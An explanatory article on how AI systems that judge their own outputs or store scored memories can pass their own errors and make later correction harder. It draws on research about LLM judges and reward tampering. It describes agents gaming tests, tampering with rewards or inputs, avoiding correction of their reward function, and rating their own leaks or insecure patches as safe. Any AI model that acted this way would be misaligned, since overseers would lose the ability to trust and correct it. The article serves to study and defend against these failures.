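# Self-confirmation loops in AI systems: how judging one's own outputs can make later correction infeasible

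## The claim and the parts of an AI system it concerns

In a self-confirmation loop, an AI system can influence the signal that people or software use to judge it, and that signal controls the system's further behaviour. Such loops appear when a company lets a model grade its own answers to spare human reviewers the work, or lets it take notes on past work and rely on them later. A system that grades itself may pass its own mistakes. A stronger claim appeared in an informal 2026 post on a developers' forum, which argued that these loops also remove the means of correcting mistakes. On this view, each decision the system approves for itself becomes a basis for other decisions, until undoing an error would take more resources than anyone has.

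### A refund agent

Suppose an online shop accepts returns for thirty days and uses a language model for customer service. A language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text how to continue any text it receives. It only produces text, so the shop's engineers make an agent of it by running it in a loop with other software. The model reads a customer's message and writes an instruction, such as to look up an order. The software carries out the instruction and returns the result as text. The model then either writes another instruction or replies to the customer. Each instruction is a tool call, and the full record of calls and results, from request to reply, is a trajectory.

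Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated support desk along these lines. Its seven tools include one that checks whether an order qualifies for a refund and another that pays the refund. The desk's written procedure puts the check first, but nothing enforces this, so the payment tool will refund an order the agent never checked, as a real payments interface would.

A customer writes on day forty about a kettle that has stopped working. The agent skips the eligibility check, refunds the full price and sends a courteous reply. The shop has too few staff to read every case, so it gives the request and the reply to a language model and asks whether the agent handled the case well. This is a model acting as judge. It can be a different model from the agent's, but here the shop uses the same one for both. If the verdict is favourable, the case closes. Otherwise it goes to a member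 of staff, who can still stop the payment. The verdict is a judging signal, meaning any score, test result or reward that decides whether an output or a change is acceptable. The point where the case either closes or goes to a person is a gate.

If the customer's message leaves out the purchase date, a judge that reads only the message and the reply cannot tell that the refund broke the rule. Mohammadi tested this kind of judge by introducing one fault into each of a set of correct trajectories and comparing the judge's verdicts on the faulty and original versions. On four kinds of fault that left the reply unchanged, the judge flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs, but it flagged the matching correct runs exactly as often, so the flags were not evidence that it had detected the faults. When the same model saw every step and was instructed to check each one, it flagged all 200 of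 these faults and none of 100 correct runs. The agent was a fixed script and the judge a separate model, so the judge missed the faults because of what it was given to read, not because it favoured its own outputs.

The kettle case can affect later decisions because the agent keeps an external memory, a store of text outside the model. Before the model acts, the software looks up similar old cases and adds them to the text the model reads. This changes the agent's behaviour without changing the model's parameters, the numbers set by training. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes this as a feedback loop, in which the agent's decisions determine what enters the memory and the memory shapes later decisions, so one bad entry can pollute the store for many steps.

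Each entry in the shop's memory carries a score. In ordinary training, a reward is a number the learning algorithm uses to determine which outputs to make more likely. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) argues that a score in memory acts as a reward too, even without training, because it affects which past episodes the agent reuses and how far it trusts them. On a benchmark, the score can come from a known correct answer. A working shop seldom has one when an entry is written, so the agent or a closely related model supplies the score. The kettle refund therefore enters the memory as a success, with the lesson that the agent should refund in full when a customer reports a fault after the return period. A month later, someone writes about a toaster on day sixty. The software retrieves the kettle case, the agent follows it, and the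 judge approves. The memory now holds two precedents for a policy the shop never adopted.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar failure, in which a service agent's memory links refunds with good feedback and the agent then offers refunds to customers who have not asked for them. The paper also tests the general pattern on forty cases from sales, service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and the feedback on them. In more than 60% of the cases, leading models of the time, including Gemini-2.5-Pro, took the action that had scored well before, against the interests of the user or the business. The researchers wrote these histories by hand, so the test shows that a record of scored actions can steer an agent, but not whether an agent that grades itself would produce such a record.

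### From feedback loop to lost options

The forum post's author names four mechanisms that can produce a self-confirmation loop, and the refund agent already has three of them. It has a self-evaluation gate, because a model's verdict directly decides whether a case closes. In other systems, such a gate might decide whether a new version goes live or gains new access. The agent also has a tool-use loop, in which the model decides when to stop, and memory write-back, which turns outputs into lasting records that change later decisions. The fourth mechanism, self-modifying rules, would appear if the shop let the agent turn its lessons into policy, for example by dropping the eligibility check for orders under forty euros. The author considers none of these mechanisms harmful in itself, but sees a problem when the system has no independent judge and the loop also shortens the time between decisions.

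A feedback loop amplifies constraints, which accumulate and cause the option space for correction to collapse. A constraint is anything that a later correction would have to respect or undo, and the option space is the set of corrections that the operators can still carry out. In the shop, the finance team bases next year's budget on the current refund rate, regular customers learn that late returns are accepted and buy accordingly, and a stock system adjusts its orders to the number of returned kettles. Each of these makes the original decision harder to reverse, though none of the people or programs involved has examined it.

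According to the same account, the gate itself also drifts. "Passing" comes to mean whatever the system already does, while outside checks get shorter or stop blocking anything. A judge model that consults earlier cases would not flag a late refund as unusual once several hundred of them are in the memory as successes. In this account, changes are also made faster than they are reviewed, and some permanently remove a way to return to an earlier state.

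The post is a source of modest standing, from a small independent project around FIT (Force-Information-Time), a general framework for describing how complex systems change. *Force-Information-Time*, by the independent researcher Huang, centers on the idea that systems evolve by accumulating structure, which narrows their future possibilities. Huang applies this to neural networks, technological lock-in, rigid institutions and shifts of scientific paradigm, and presents the framework as a language for asking better questions, not as a theory of everything or a forecasting tool. The collapsing option space in the forum post seems to apply this earlier idea about systems in general. It does not come from observing deployed AI systems.

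The post links to a demonstration notebook, a document of runnable code, with a self-evaluating tool loop that runs with and without an independent check. Without the check, changes speed up and the delay before evaluation finishes grows sharply. Because the author chose the rules, the demonstration can show that the steps fit together, but not how often real organisations end up in this position. The post contains no field data. Its author proposes some metrics and safeguards, and asks readers for counterexamples and for real cases in which a system judged itself and its operators later could not undo the result.

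### The argument in steps

The claim has little direct support, so the numbered list below breaks it into parts that other research can test separately.

1. The system influences its judging signal.
2. The judging signal gates the system's later behaviour.
3. Decisions that pass the gate create dependencies, that is, records, expectations and other systems that rely on them.
4. Dependencies accumulate faster than anyone reviews them.
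5. Therefore the feasible corrections run out.

Evidence for premise 1 has to compare the judging signal with something outside the loop. In the notation of Asadolahi and colleagues, *r* is the score that the agent or a related model gave an episode, *U* is the episode's true usefulness as established afterwards, and *b* = *r* − *U* is the bias. If wrong episodes have *U* = 0, their scores are inflated when the average of *b* over those episodes is greater than zero. The shop could estimate this average by having an auditor apply the written returns policy to a sample of approved refunds. Inflation alone would not establish premise 1, because a judge that approves too readily would inflate everyone's scores alike. To show influence, an investigator must change something about the system that produced the work, hold the quality of the work constant, and find that the signal changes. One such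 test would be to submit the same reply to the same judge under another agent's name.

For premise 2 the investigator varies the signal and watches the behaviour. Asadolahi and colleagues look for a positive covariance, among wrong memories only, between the bias *b* and the number of times *n* that the agent reuses the memory:

Cov(*b*, *n* | *U* = 0) > 0

The wrong memories with the most inflated scores also have the most influence on later work. This combination of inflation and reuse has been reported in memory stores from several model families. A proof also shows that the gate need not be an explicit threshold. Suppose the software retrieves old cases by similarity alone, but the agent gives more weight to retrieved cases with higher scores. If a case has a weight of 0.2 with a score of zero and 0.8 with an inflated score, inflation multiplies its influence by four, even though it is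 retrieved no more often.

*MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) manipulated feedback more directly. It gave agents a memory that mixed sound and misleading entries, ran three rounds of related tasks and stored each response for the next round. In one condition, a simulated user also praised risky shortcuts and complained about safe but costly answers. Between the first and third rounds, the share of unsafe responses from the model Qwen3-235B on question-and-answer tasks stayed at 76.9% without feedback and rose from 76.9% to 83.1% with it. On tasks with tools, it rose from 77.1% to 83.1% without feedback and from 74.7% to 90.4% with it. The feedback clearly mattered, and on the question-and-answer tasks storage alone did not make this model worse. But the feedback came from outside the agent, so the result bears on premise 2 and does not support premise 1.

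Dependencies, the subject of premise 3, are harder to observe because somebody has to trace what depends on a given decision. This is at least possible inside a memory store. According to *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026), deleting a lesson does not revise the trajectories an agent produced under its influence or remove further lessons the agent drew from those trajectories. If the shop deletes the lesson about late faults, the toaster case remains, and the agent may infer the same rule from it again. A good test would delete a false lesson, check whether the error returns, and count how many other records must be deleted before it stops returning. The count would not include the finance team's budget or the customers' expectations, which leave no trace in the agent's logs.

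The forum post does not consider that a human clerk who wrongly approves a late refund also creates a precedent, and that the budget and stock orders adapt to it in the same way. Premises 3 and 4 would therefore hold for many organisations that use no AI. Self-approval could still make things worse by letting more errors through or hiding them for longer. Showing this would require testing the same agent with the same customers twice, once with the agent's own model approving refunds and once with an independent judge whose errors have other causes and which the agent cannot alter.

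Premise 4 requires measuring how fast new dependencies form and how fast reviewers deal with them over the same period. Counting case by case would overstate the problem, because an audit of fifty refunds could expose the late-return error behind thousands. The useful figure is how long a class of error survives before somebody finds it.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not follow from them alone, because dependencies can multiply while a useful correction stays easy. The shop can start requiring an eligibility check before every payment tomorrow and write off the money it has already paid. Returning to the earlier state gets harder, because the shop would have to recover the payments, clean the memory, redo the budget and reset customers' expectations. Feasible corrections literally run out only when every worthwhile correction, even a partial one, requires more time,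 money or authority than the organisation can provide. Evidence for that would be a list of available corrections and what each requires, drawn up soon after the error began and again some months later.

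## What it means for a system to influence its own judge

In a weak sense, every system influences its judging signal. If the refund agent starts checking eligibility before it pays, its work improves, and any competent judge passes more of it. Premise 1 is about coupling, the degree to which the signal depends on anything about the system other than the quality of its work.

### Three kinds of coupling

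Suppose the shop counts its thirty days from delivery. Most shops count from purchase, and the model learned that rule from its training text. A customer writes thirty-two days after purchase and twenty-eight days after delivery, and the agent turns her down. The judge runs on the same model, also counts from purchase, and approves the refusal. This is shared error, because the judge makes the same mistake as the agent and the agent did nothing to obtain the approval.

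A system influences evidence when it shapes what the judge sees. The agent writes the reply that the judge reads, so the judge may approve a reply that calls the order eligible even if the agent never looked the order up. The agent need not intend to deceive, because a habit of writing confident, courteous replies has the same effect when the judge cannot see the tool calls.

A system controls its judge if it can change the criteria or the score, for example by editing the judge's instructions or overwriting a stored verdict. When a gate relies on earlier approved cases, its decisions can drift, which is a slower form of the same control.

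A system has to act to influence the evidence or control the judge, but shared error comes from a common cause, here the training text, and exists before the first customer writes. Shared error still makes the signal depend on the system. If the shop switched to an agent that made as many mistakes of a different kind, the same judge would catch more of them, and the pass rate would fall with no change in quality. Taking away the agent's write permissions ends its control of the judge, and giving the judge the order records limits the agent's influence on evidence, but neither corrects a misreading the agent and judge share. The shop would discover that misreading only by comparing verdicts with answers from another source.

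In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues drew the two active kinds of coupling as paths in a causal influence diagram. Their setting is reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns which actions bring the most reward. Arrows in the diagram run from causes to effects, connecting the agent's decisions, its rewards and other parts of the world. The agent can have an incentive to influence some part of the world as a means to reward only if that part lies on a chain of arrows from a decision to a reward. Such a chain doesn't prove that the incentive exists, because an arrow marks only a possible effect.

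An action is meant to affect the reward by changing the state of the world, but reward tampering opens another route. In reward function tampering, the action changes the rule that turns a state into a reward, which corresponds to control of the judge. In input tampering, the action changes how the observations that the rule receives relate to the world, which corresponds to influence on evidence. For example, a hypothetical self-driving car could exploit a fault in its GPS receiver to appear to be at its destination, and then stop driving. Shared error arises without any tampering, and a causal diagram would show it as a common cause with one arrow to the agent's action and another to the verdict. A designer can therefore remove every incentive to tamper and still have a judge that misses the agent's mistakes.

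Everitt and colleagues illustrate the incentive with a small grid world. The agent should push diamonds into a goal area, but its initial reward function wrongly rewards rocks. If the agent visits the user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also step on squares that flip the values of rocks and diamonds. An agent that maximises the reward it receives makes both values positive and collects both rocks and diamonds.

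The researchers then consider agents that rate their plans by their current reward function, so they gain nothing by rewriting it. If such an agent takes into account how a corrected function would change its later actions, it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. If it ignores this effect, it lets the user correct the function and collects diamonds. So an agent with no reason to rewrite its judge may still have a reason to stop others from correcting it. These results concern ideal agents in a model, and the researchers did not observe them in deployed language models.

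A system may be able to influence its judge even when the judge is human. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) distinguishes wireheading, in which an agent rewrites the code of its reward function, from feedback tampering, in which the agent influences the people whose ratings train that function.

### What a pass is worth

Whatever its source, coupling matters because it lets more wrong outputs pass. Let *p* be the probability that an output is correct before anyone judges it, *a* the probability that a correct output passes, and *b* the probability that a wrong one passes. A fraction *pa* of all outputs is correct and passes, and a fraction (1 − *p*)*b* is wrong and passes. The probability that a passed output is correct is therefore

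P(correct | pass) = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

If the refund agent handles 1,000 cases and gets 800 right, then *p* = 0.8. With *a* = 0.95, the judge passes 760 of the correct cases. The total number it passes also depends on how many of the 200 wrong cases it accepts.

| *b* | Wrong cases that pass | Probability that a passed case is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 40 | 760/800 = 0.95 |
| 0.70 | 140 | 760/900 = 0.84 |
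| 0.95 | 190 | 760/950 = 0.80 |

When *b* = 0.95, a pass does not change the probability, so it gives no information about the case. The judge still rejects fifty cases in every thousand, so staff may think it is selective.

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) subtract *p* from this probability and call the difference verifier gain. In the table, verifier gain is fifteen points, then four, then zero. They also had models answer up to ten times, stopping when a judge accepted an answer, and verifier gain predicted the resulting improvement well.

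The effect of a second verdict is easier to see in odds. The odds of correct to wrong start at 4 to 1, and a pass multiplies them by *a*/*b*. With *b* = 0.2 the factor is 4.75, which raises the odds to 19 to 1, a probability of 0.95. If a second judge has the same rates and errs independently, its pass multiplies the odds by 4.75 again, to about 90 to 1, a probability of 0.99. If the shop instead asks the first judge again and that judge always repeats its verdict, a second pass is certain after the first, so its factor is 1 and the probability stays at 0.95.

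Most pairs of judges fall between these extremes. A second judge might also pass 20% of all wrong cases, but 60% of the wrong cases that the first judge passed. Its approval would then multiply the odds by 0.95/0.6, or about 1.6, and raise the probability to only 0.97.

*Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) bounds how much evidence a strongly coupled judge can provide. If a judge accepts 99% of wrong outputs, an acceptance provides at most about 0.014 bits of evidence, where one bit doubles the odds that the output is correct. The judge with *b* = 0.2 provides more than two bits. The paper also proves that if a judge's verdicts depend on correctness only through the output and a shared blind spot, any number of verdicts provides no more information than knowing the blind spot would. An operator who counts ten such approvals as ten separate pieces of evidence becomes more confident without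 good reason.

The paper calls *b* "error coupling", but a careless judge that approves everything also has *b* = 1, even if it shares no one's blind spots. The cause of a given *b* doesn't change the value of a single pass, but it matters when the shop adds another judge, because a more careful copy of the same model can make up for carelessness but not for a misreading built into the model.

In practice, AI judges usually give the same rating when they judge the same response again. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), two small language models rated each response three times. Exact consistency was 97.3% for LLaMA-3-8B and 92.3% for Qwen2.5-7B. LLaMA, though more consistent, agreed less with human raters, and its ratings on mathematics were almost uncorrelated with theirs. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) also found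 strong correlation between repeated judgments of the same item, in every setting it examined with seven open-weight models.

Starting the judge in a fresh conversation may help more than asking again in the same one, because the judge then does not see the reasoning that led to the mistake. *Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs* recommends this, but notes that blind spots in the model's parameters remain and that its supporting observations did not come from a controlled experiment.

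### Whether a second model is independent

The shop could also buy a judge from another developer. How much this helps depends on how often different models make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 models on one public leaderboard of multiple-choice questions and 349 on another. For each pair of models, they looked only at questions both got wrong, because two good models often agree by being right. On the smaller leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On the larger one, the figures were 42% and 13%.

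Having the same developer raised this agreement by only about two points on the smaller leaderboard and seven on the larger, after adjustment for accuracy and other features. More accurate models shared more errors, even across developers. When the researchers graded other models against a strong model's answers, weaker models were overrated, because wrong answers counted as correct whenever the strong model had given them too. Random choice is a low baseline because some wrong answers also tempt people, so part of the agreement may come from the questions and not from what the models have in common.

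Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether similarity affects verdicts. Their measure compares the observed agreement between two models, *c*obs, with the agreement *c*exp that independent models of the same accuracy would reach:

similarity = (*c*obs − *c*exp) / (1 − *c*exp)

The correction is needed because two independent models with 90% accuracy are both right on 81% of questions. It also uses the probabilities that models assign to each option and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

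Nine judges then marked free-text answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers adjusted for the models' true accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). The researchers note that this is a correlation, since nobody has a way to make a model less similar without also changing its abilities. In a separate comparison of 130 models, the mistakes of more capable models were more alike.

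These shared mistakes sharply reduce the value of a panel. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and took the majority of 100 human labels as correct. If *k* judges make errors with an average correlation φ, they carry as much information as this number of independent judges:

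*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

With a correlation of φ = 0.39, the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that above 2.6. All nine were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if they were independent. When the verdict was unanimous, it was wrong 9% of the time. Each of the three most strongly correlated pairs consisted of models from different developers.

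Ambiguous sentences explain only part of this. The panel was worth only 2.7 votes on items where at least 80% of the human annotators agreed, while simulated human panels were worth four to six on the full sets of items. *RoPoLL* (2026) estimates a ceiling of 1.4 to 2 votes for a pool of thirteen judges. That estimate uses the correlation between the judges' scores rather than their errors, so it also includes agreement between judges that are both right.

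Using a different type of judge may help little. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a decision model, another kind of automated judge. The data do not show whether shared training, unstated grading conventions or disagreement among the human raters caused this overlap.

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) reports a result that looks like a counterexample but may only reflect how overlap was measured. Among twelve models answering commonsense questions, Claude Opus 4.7 had the least overlap in failures with the others. It was also the strongest model in the group. The measure divides the number of questions both models failed by the number that at least one of them failed, so a model with few failures gets a low overlap with weaker ones almost automatically.

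Lu and colleagues provide better evidence for using a second model. They compared 37 models on nine sets of tasks and found that models gained least from checking their own answers, somewhat more from a judge in the same family, and most from a judge in another family. The more a judge's own solutions resembled those it was checking, the more wrong answers it accepted. A second model is therefore worth having, but the shop should not treat its approval as fully independent.

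### How the loop differs from related ideas

Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target. This can happen without any influence on the judge. If the shop tries ten agents and keeps the one with the highest score from an imperfect but independent judge, the winner's score will probably overstate its quality, because it won partly by luck. A self-confirmation loop can also occur without a target. The agent that counts from the wrong date passes its own mistake even if nobody has trained it to please the judge.

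In reward hacking, an agent gets a high reward without doing the intended task. For example, an agent scored on how quickly it closes cases might close them without answering them. Everitt and colleagues distinguish this gaming of an unaltered reward function from reward tampering, in which the agent interferes with the process that produces the reward. Either can become part of a self-confirmation loop if the score determines what the agent may do or remember next. Gaming can also create coupling where there was none. If training favours whatever an independent judge approves, the agent's remaining errors will increasingly be ones the judge misses, so *b* rises even though the judge hasn't changed.

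Human confirmation bias is a person's tendency to seek and interpret evidence in ways that favour an existing belief. A self-confirmation loop instead arises from how a system and its judge are connected. The nearest equivalent to confirmation bias in a model is self-preference, the tendency to rate its own outputs above equally good ones from others, but a loop can persist without it if the system and its judge make the same errors.

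A self-fulfilling prophecy makes itself true. If the shop's software predicts that kettles will sell badly and so orders only a few, the shop can sell only a few. An independent auditor would find the prediction correct, and the shop could discover the problem only by learning what would have happened with more stock. An approved late refund, by contrast, still breaks the written policy, so an auditor can find the error by reading the policy. That check stops working if the managers eventually rewrite the policy to match what the agent has been doing.

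### Hard cases

Under the definition in *A low-friction, two-week pilot with 3 metrics (VL/RDPR/GBR)*, the forum post behind the claim, a self-confirmation loop requires that a system influence the signal that judges it and that this signal gate its later work. For example, a model might write mathematical proofs while a formal checker such as Lean decides which ones enter a library that the model later uses. The checker's verdict gates later work, but the checker applies fixed rules of logic, so the model can raise its pass rate only by writing valid proofs. This arrangement is therefore not a self-confirmation loop. It becomes one if the model also translates the theorem into the checker's language, because the model then sets part of the criterion. A translation that weakens the theorem lets a valid proof of the wrong statement pass, so someone outside the loop has to check the translation.

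A model that writes the tests its own program must pass is harder to classify. Running a test is an external check, since a faulty program can crash however confident the model was. But the model has chosen what to test. If it wrongly counts the return period from purchase in both the program and the test, the test passes because both contain the same error. If it deletes a failing test, it controls the judge. The model loses most of its influence over the result when a member of staff supplies the cases and expected answers, and the model only turns them into code. The source of the expected answers therefore matters more than who wrote the test code.

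A system normally can't control a judge from another developer, but it still writes what the judge reads, and the two still share some errors. The forum post lists gating by a language-model judge among its mechanisms but does not address who built the judge. It is more useful to treat independence as a matter of degree and estimate *b* from a sample of the system's own known errors. The judge's overall accuracy is a poor substitute because it includes errors this system never makes.

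A system can also confirm itself and be right. The definition still applies because it concerns the connection between the system and the signal, not whether the verdict is correct. Suppose the agent handles 99% of cases correctly and its judge passes everything. The shop may reasonably accept a 1% error rate, but the judge does not contribute to the agent's accuracy. If the shop later shortens the return period from thirty days to fourteen and the agent keeps applying the old one, accuracy falls while the pass rate stays at 100%.

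### When checking is easier than generating

One objection is that self-judging often adds information, because checking an answer can be easier than finding it. Checking a completed sudoku, for example, takes far less time than solving one. In the formula, a model judging itself can have a *b* well below *a*, in which case its approval is evidence.

In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured this advantage as the generation-verification gap, which is the accuracy of a model's answers after it filters them by its own verdicts, minus their accuracy before. For pass-or-fail verdicts, this is the same idea as verifier gain. On small sudoku puzzles, filtering raised the largest Qwen-2 model's accuracy by 17 percentage points from 8.8%, while the smaller Qwen-2 models gained essentially nothing. On factual questions, every Qwen-2 model gained less than one point. The researchers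 suggest that producing a fact and recognising it depend on the same knowledge.

*The Future of Facts* (2026) argues that the test found no gap between generating and checking because of the particular facts it used, and that the result does not hold for facts in general. It also cites work on other tasks where models generate better than they check.

Lu and colleagues found that checking helped more on logic and mathematics than on knowledge questions, but that self-checking helped little on any task. They attribute this to newer reasoning models already checking themselves while solving, so a separate verdict from the same model mostly repeats that work. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5 families.

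The reply is therefore correct for many single verdicts. Comparing a purchase date with a written limit is easy, and the refund agent's own model could catch many skipped checks if it saw the order record. It would have more trouble catching a misreading of the policy, because it would misread the policy the same way when judging.

The reply is weaker for a loop, in which verdicts affect what the system does next. If the model is trained on the answers that passed the judge with *b* = 0.2 and reproduces them faithfully, 95% of its answers will be correct, but the wrong 5% will be the kind this judge accepts. In the next round *b* is close to 1, so the filter removes almost nothing. Song and colleagues saw a similar decline when they repeatedly trained models on their own filtered answers to school mathematics problems. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate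 for small and large models. The answers also became less varied, possibly because the models could not recognise correct answers that they seldom produced.

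## Self-evaluation as a gate on outputs and releases

At the refund shop's gate, a case either closes or goes to a member of staff. Many gates also let the agent try again. For example, the agent drafts a reply, and the same model or a related one scores it from 0 to 10. If the score reaches a threshold, say 7, the software sends the reply to the customer. If not, the software returns the draft to the agent with the scoring model's comments. After five failed attempts, it escalates the case to a person.

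If an agent can retry after a rejection, the gate is less likely to stop an error than a single check by the judge would be. Suppose the agent has misread the policy, so every draft is wrong, and the judge independently passes each draft with a probability of 0.2. With one attempt, 20% of these cases get through. With five, the probability that at least one draft passes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The share of these cases that reaches staff falls from 80% to about 33%. The judge's comments may help the agent fix a real fault, but they also show it what this judge looks for.

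A similar gate can decide whether a new version of the agent replaces the old one. The developer runs the new version on test cases, a model scores the results, and the version goes live if its average score is high enough. A mistaken approval here affects every case the new version handles until somebody withdraws it, rather than the one customer affected by a wrongly approved reply. If the shop upgrades the agent and the judge together, both can start making the same new misreading without lowering the pass rate.

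### How the standard drifts

Operators have to revise a gate's standard as products and policies change. If they base the revision on outputs the gate has already passed, the gate's past errors become part of the new standard.

Suppose the written limit for refunds is day thirty, but the judge is given the most recently approved late refund as an example of what is acceptable and approves anything up to three days later. It approves a refund on day thirty-three, which becomes the new example, and then one on day thirty-six. After ten such steps it accepts day sixty, although no single decision went more than three days beyond its precedent.

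Thresholds can drift in either direction. If staff have time to review only one case in twenty, the engineers may reset the threshold each month so that 95% of cases pass. When the agent gets worse, its scores and the threshold fall together, and the pass rate stays the same. If the engineers instead reset the threshold so that the lowest-scoring twentieth of the cases that passed would now fail, it rises at every revision, because all of those cases had already cleared the old one. The gate becomes stricter by the judge's own scoring, so a judge that gives higher scores to long, courteous replies will reject short correct ones first.

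A rubric, a list of criteria that the judge marks one by one, can change in the same way. If a model rewrites the rubric to fit approved replies, it may drop the requirement to state when the return period ended, because few approved replies included that date.

These examples show how drift could happen, but there is little evidence that it does happen in working gates. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) warn in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* that models in self-improvement pipelines may end up optimised for their own preferences, but their experiments measure individual verdicts and do not follow a standard through successive revisions. An operator could check for drift by re-judging old cases with known answers after every revision. For example, the standard has changed if a refund that failed in January passes in June under the same written policy.

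### Judging an action as one's own

The easiest way to build a gate is to ask the agent a follow-up question, such as how risky its last action was. This is simple to program and reuses the processing already done on the conversation. The alternative is to copy the action into a fresh conversation and ask there. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) provides a controlled comparison of the two methods, which the earlier advice to start afresh lacked.

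Self-attribution bias is a model's tendency to rate the same action as more correct or less risky when the conversation presents it as the model's own. The paper compared three ways of asking for a rating. In the baseline, the action appeared in the user's message at the start of a new conversation. In the previous-turn format, it appeared as the model's own earlier message, and the user then asked for a rating. In the same-turn format, the model produced the action and the rating in one response. The paper separately varied whether the model had actually written the action. The stated total is ten models, but the paper lists eleven, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

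One experiment used SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems that come with tests. The researchers chose problems that a weaker model had failed to solve. Each model wrote a patch (a change to the code) and rated how likely it was to be correct. The tests then determined whether the patch worked.

The researchers summarised the ratings using AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen working patch scores higher than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5, and always scoring the working patch higher gives 1. When a model rated its own patches in a fresh conversation, the AUROC was 0.99, so it put about one pair in a hundred in the wrong order. The AUROC fell to 0.92 (about eight pairs in a hundred) in the previous-turn format and 0.89 (about eleven) in the same-turn format.

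The follow-up format raised the scores of failing patches more than those of working ones, so an operator can't fully restore the separation by raising the threshold, as they could if every score had risen by the same amount. Shared error doesn't explain the weaker separation, because the same models separated their own patches almost perfectly in a fresh conversation.

In another experiment, the researchers planted comments in code files to steer the model towards insecure code, and kept only the patches in which it complied. In one setting, the model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the conversation presented the patch as the model's own work. In a simulation where an assistant leaks confidential documents by email, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the leak's risk 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, but 0 when rating the leak as its own action. Reversals in the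 other direction were five to ten times less common. Giving a model more room to reason did not consistently help.

Stating who wrote the patch had little effect. In fresh conversations, average ratings typically differed by no more than half a point out of ten whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or nobody. Submitting the same reply under another agent's name, as suggested earlier, would therefore have missed most of this bias. Labels may matter more in other settings, since Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found that a "self" label alone could shift scores.

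A common test also makes a self-judge look more reliable than it is. A developer takes a fixed set of patches with known results, inserts them into conversations as if the judge had written them, and checks its ratings. When Khullar and colleagues did this with patches from a different model, the AUROC stayed at 0.99 in both formats. The weakness appeared only when the judge had actually written the patches, which the researchers take as a sign that models in some way recognise their own work. If the developer sets a threshold that lets through 5% of the failing patches in the fixed set, more than 5% of the judge's own failing patches will pass, because the judge gives those inflated scores.

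The evidence comes from short, simple tasks, and only the code-correctness experiment had an objective measure of quality. The researchers did not test long sessions, where an agent's action may be many steps back. In a set of simulated scams and phishing emails, some bias also appeared when the judge had not written the action, so a fixed test can sometimes detect this bias.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, had found a similar gap in arithmetic and reasoning. The benchmark places the same error, such as 1 + 1 = 3, either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer, and measures how often the model still reaches the right result. The self-correction blind spot is

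1 − P(correct | error in own answer) / P(correct | error in user's message)

A model that recovers from 80% of the user's errors and 28% of its own has a blind spot of 1 − 0.28/0.80, or 65%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across fourteen open models without special training in step-by-step reasoning, and it was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

Tsui traces the gap to training data. In ordinary collections of example answers, the median example contains no correction markers, such as "wait" or "however". The median example contains 30 of these markers in one large collection written by reasoning models and 170 in another. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, without any training. Every case in this test contained an error, so the figure doesn't account for the harm of making a model doubt correct answers.

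These were mostly errors that somebody else had inserted. When Tsui presented errors the models had made themselves as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Changing the presentation therefore recovers some errors, but the model may be unable to recognise many of the rest. This is compatible with the near-perfect ratings of patches in fresh conversations, because those judges only had to score failing patches lower than working ones, without finding the right answer.

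### Whether models prefer their own work

Self-preference is a model's bias when comparing its own output with somebody else's, usually with the names hidden, whereas self-attribution bias concerns one action presented in different ways. The modern dispute over self-preference began with *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), in which Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported that models such as GPT-4 could recognise their own news summaries and tended to prefer them. Models that recognised their own text better also favoured it more.

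A model that prefers its own summary may have written the better one. To account for this, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, used three other strong models to produce a reference verdict and subtracted it from the judge's. By this measure, the smallest Qwen2.5 model, with half a billion parameters, overstated its own win rate by 41.7 percentage points, while the 14-billion-parameter version overstated its own by only 2.1. Rewriting both answers in the same style reduced the bias, from 18.7 points to 7.2 for Llama-3.1-8B, which suggests that part of the preference is for a familiar style. The reference verdicts matched human choices on only 74 of 100 examples.

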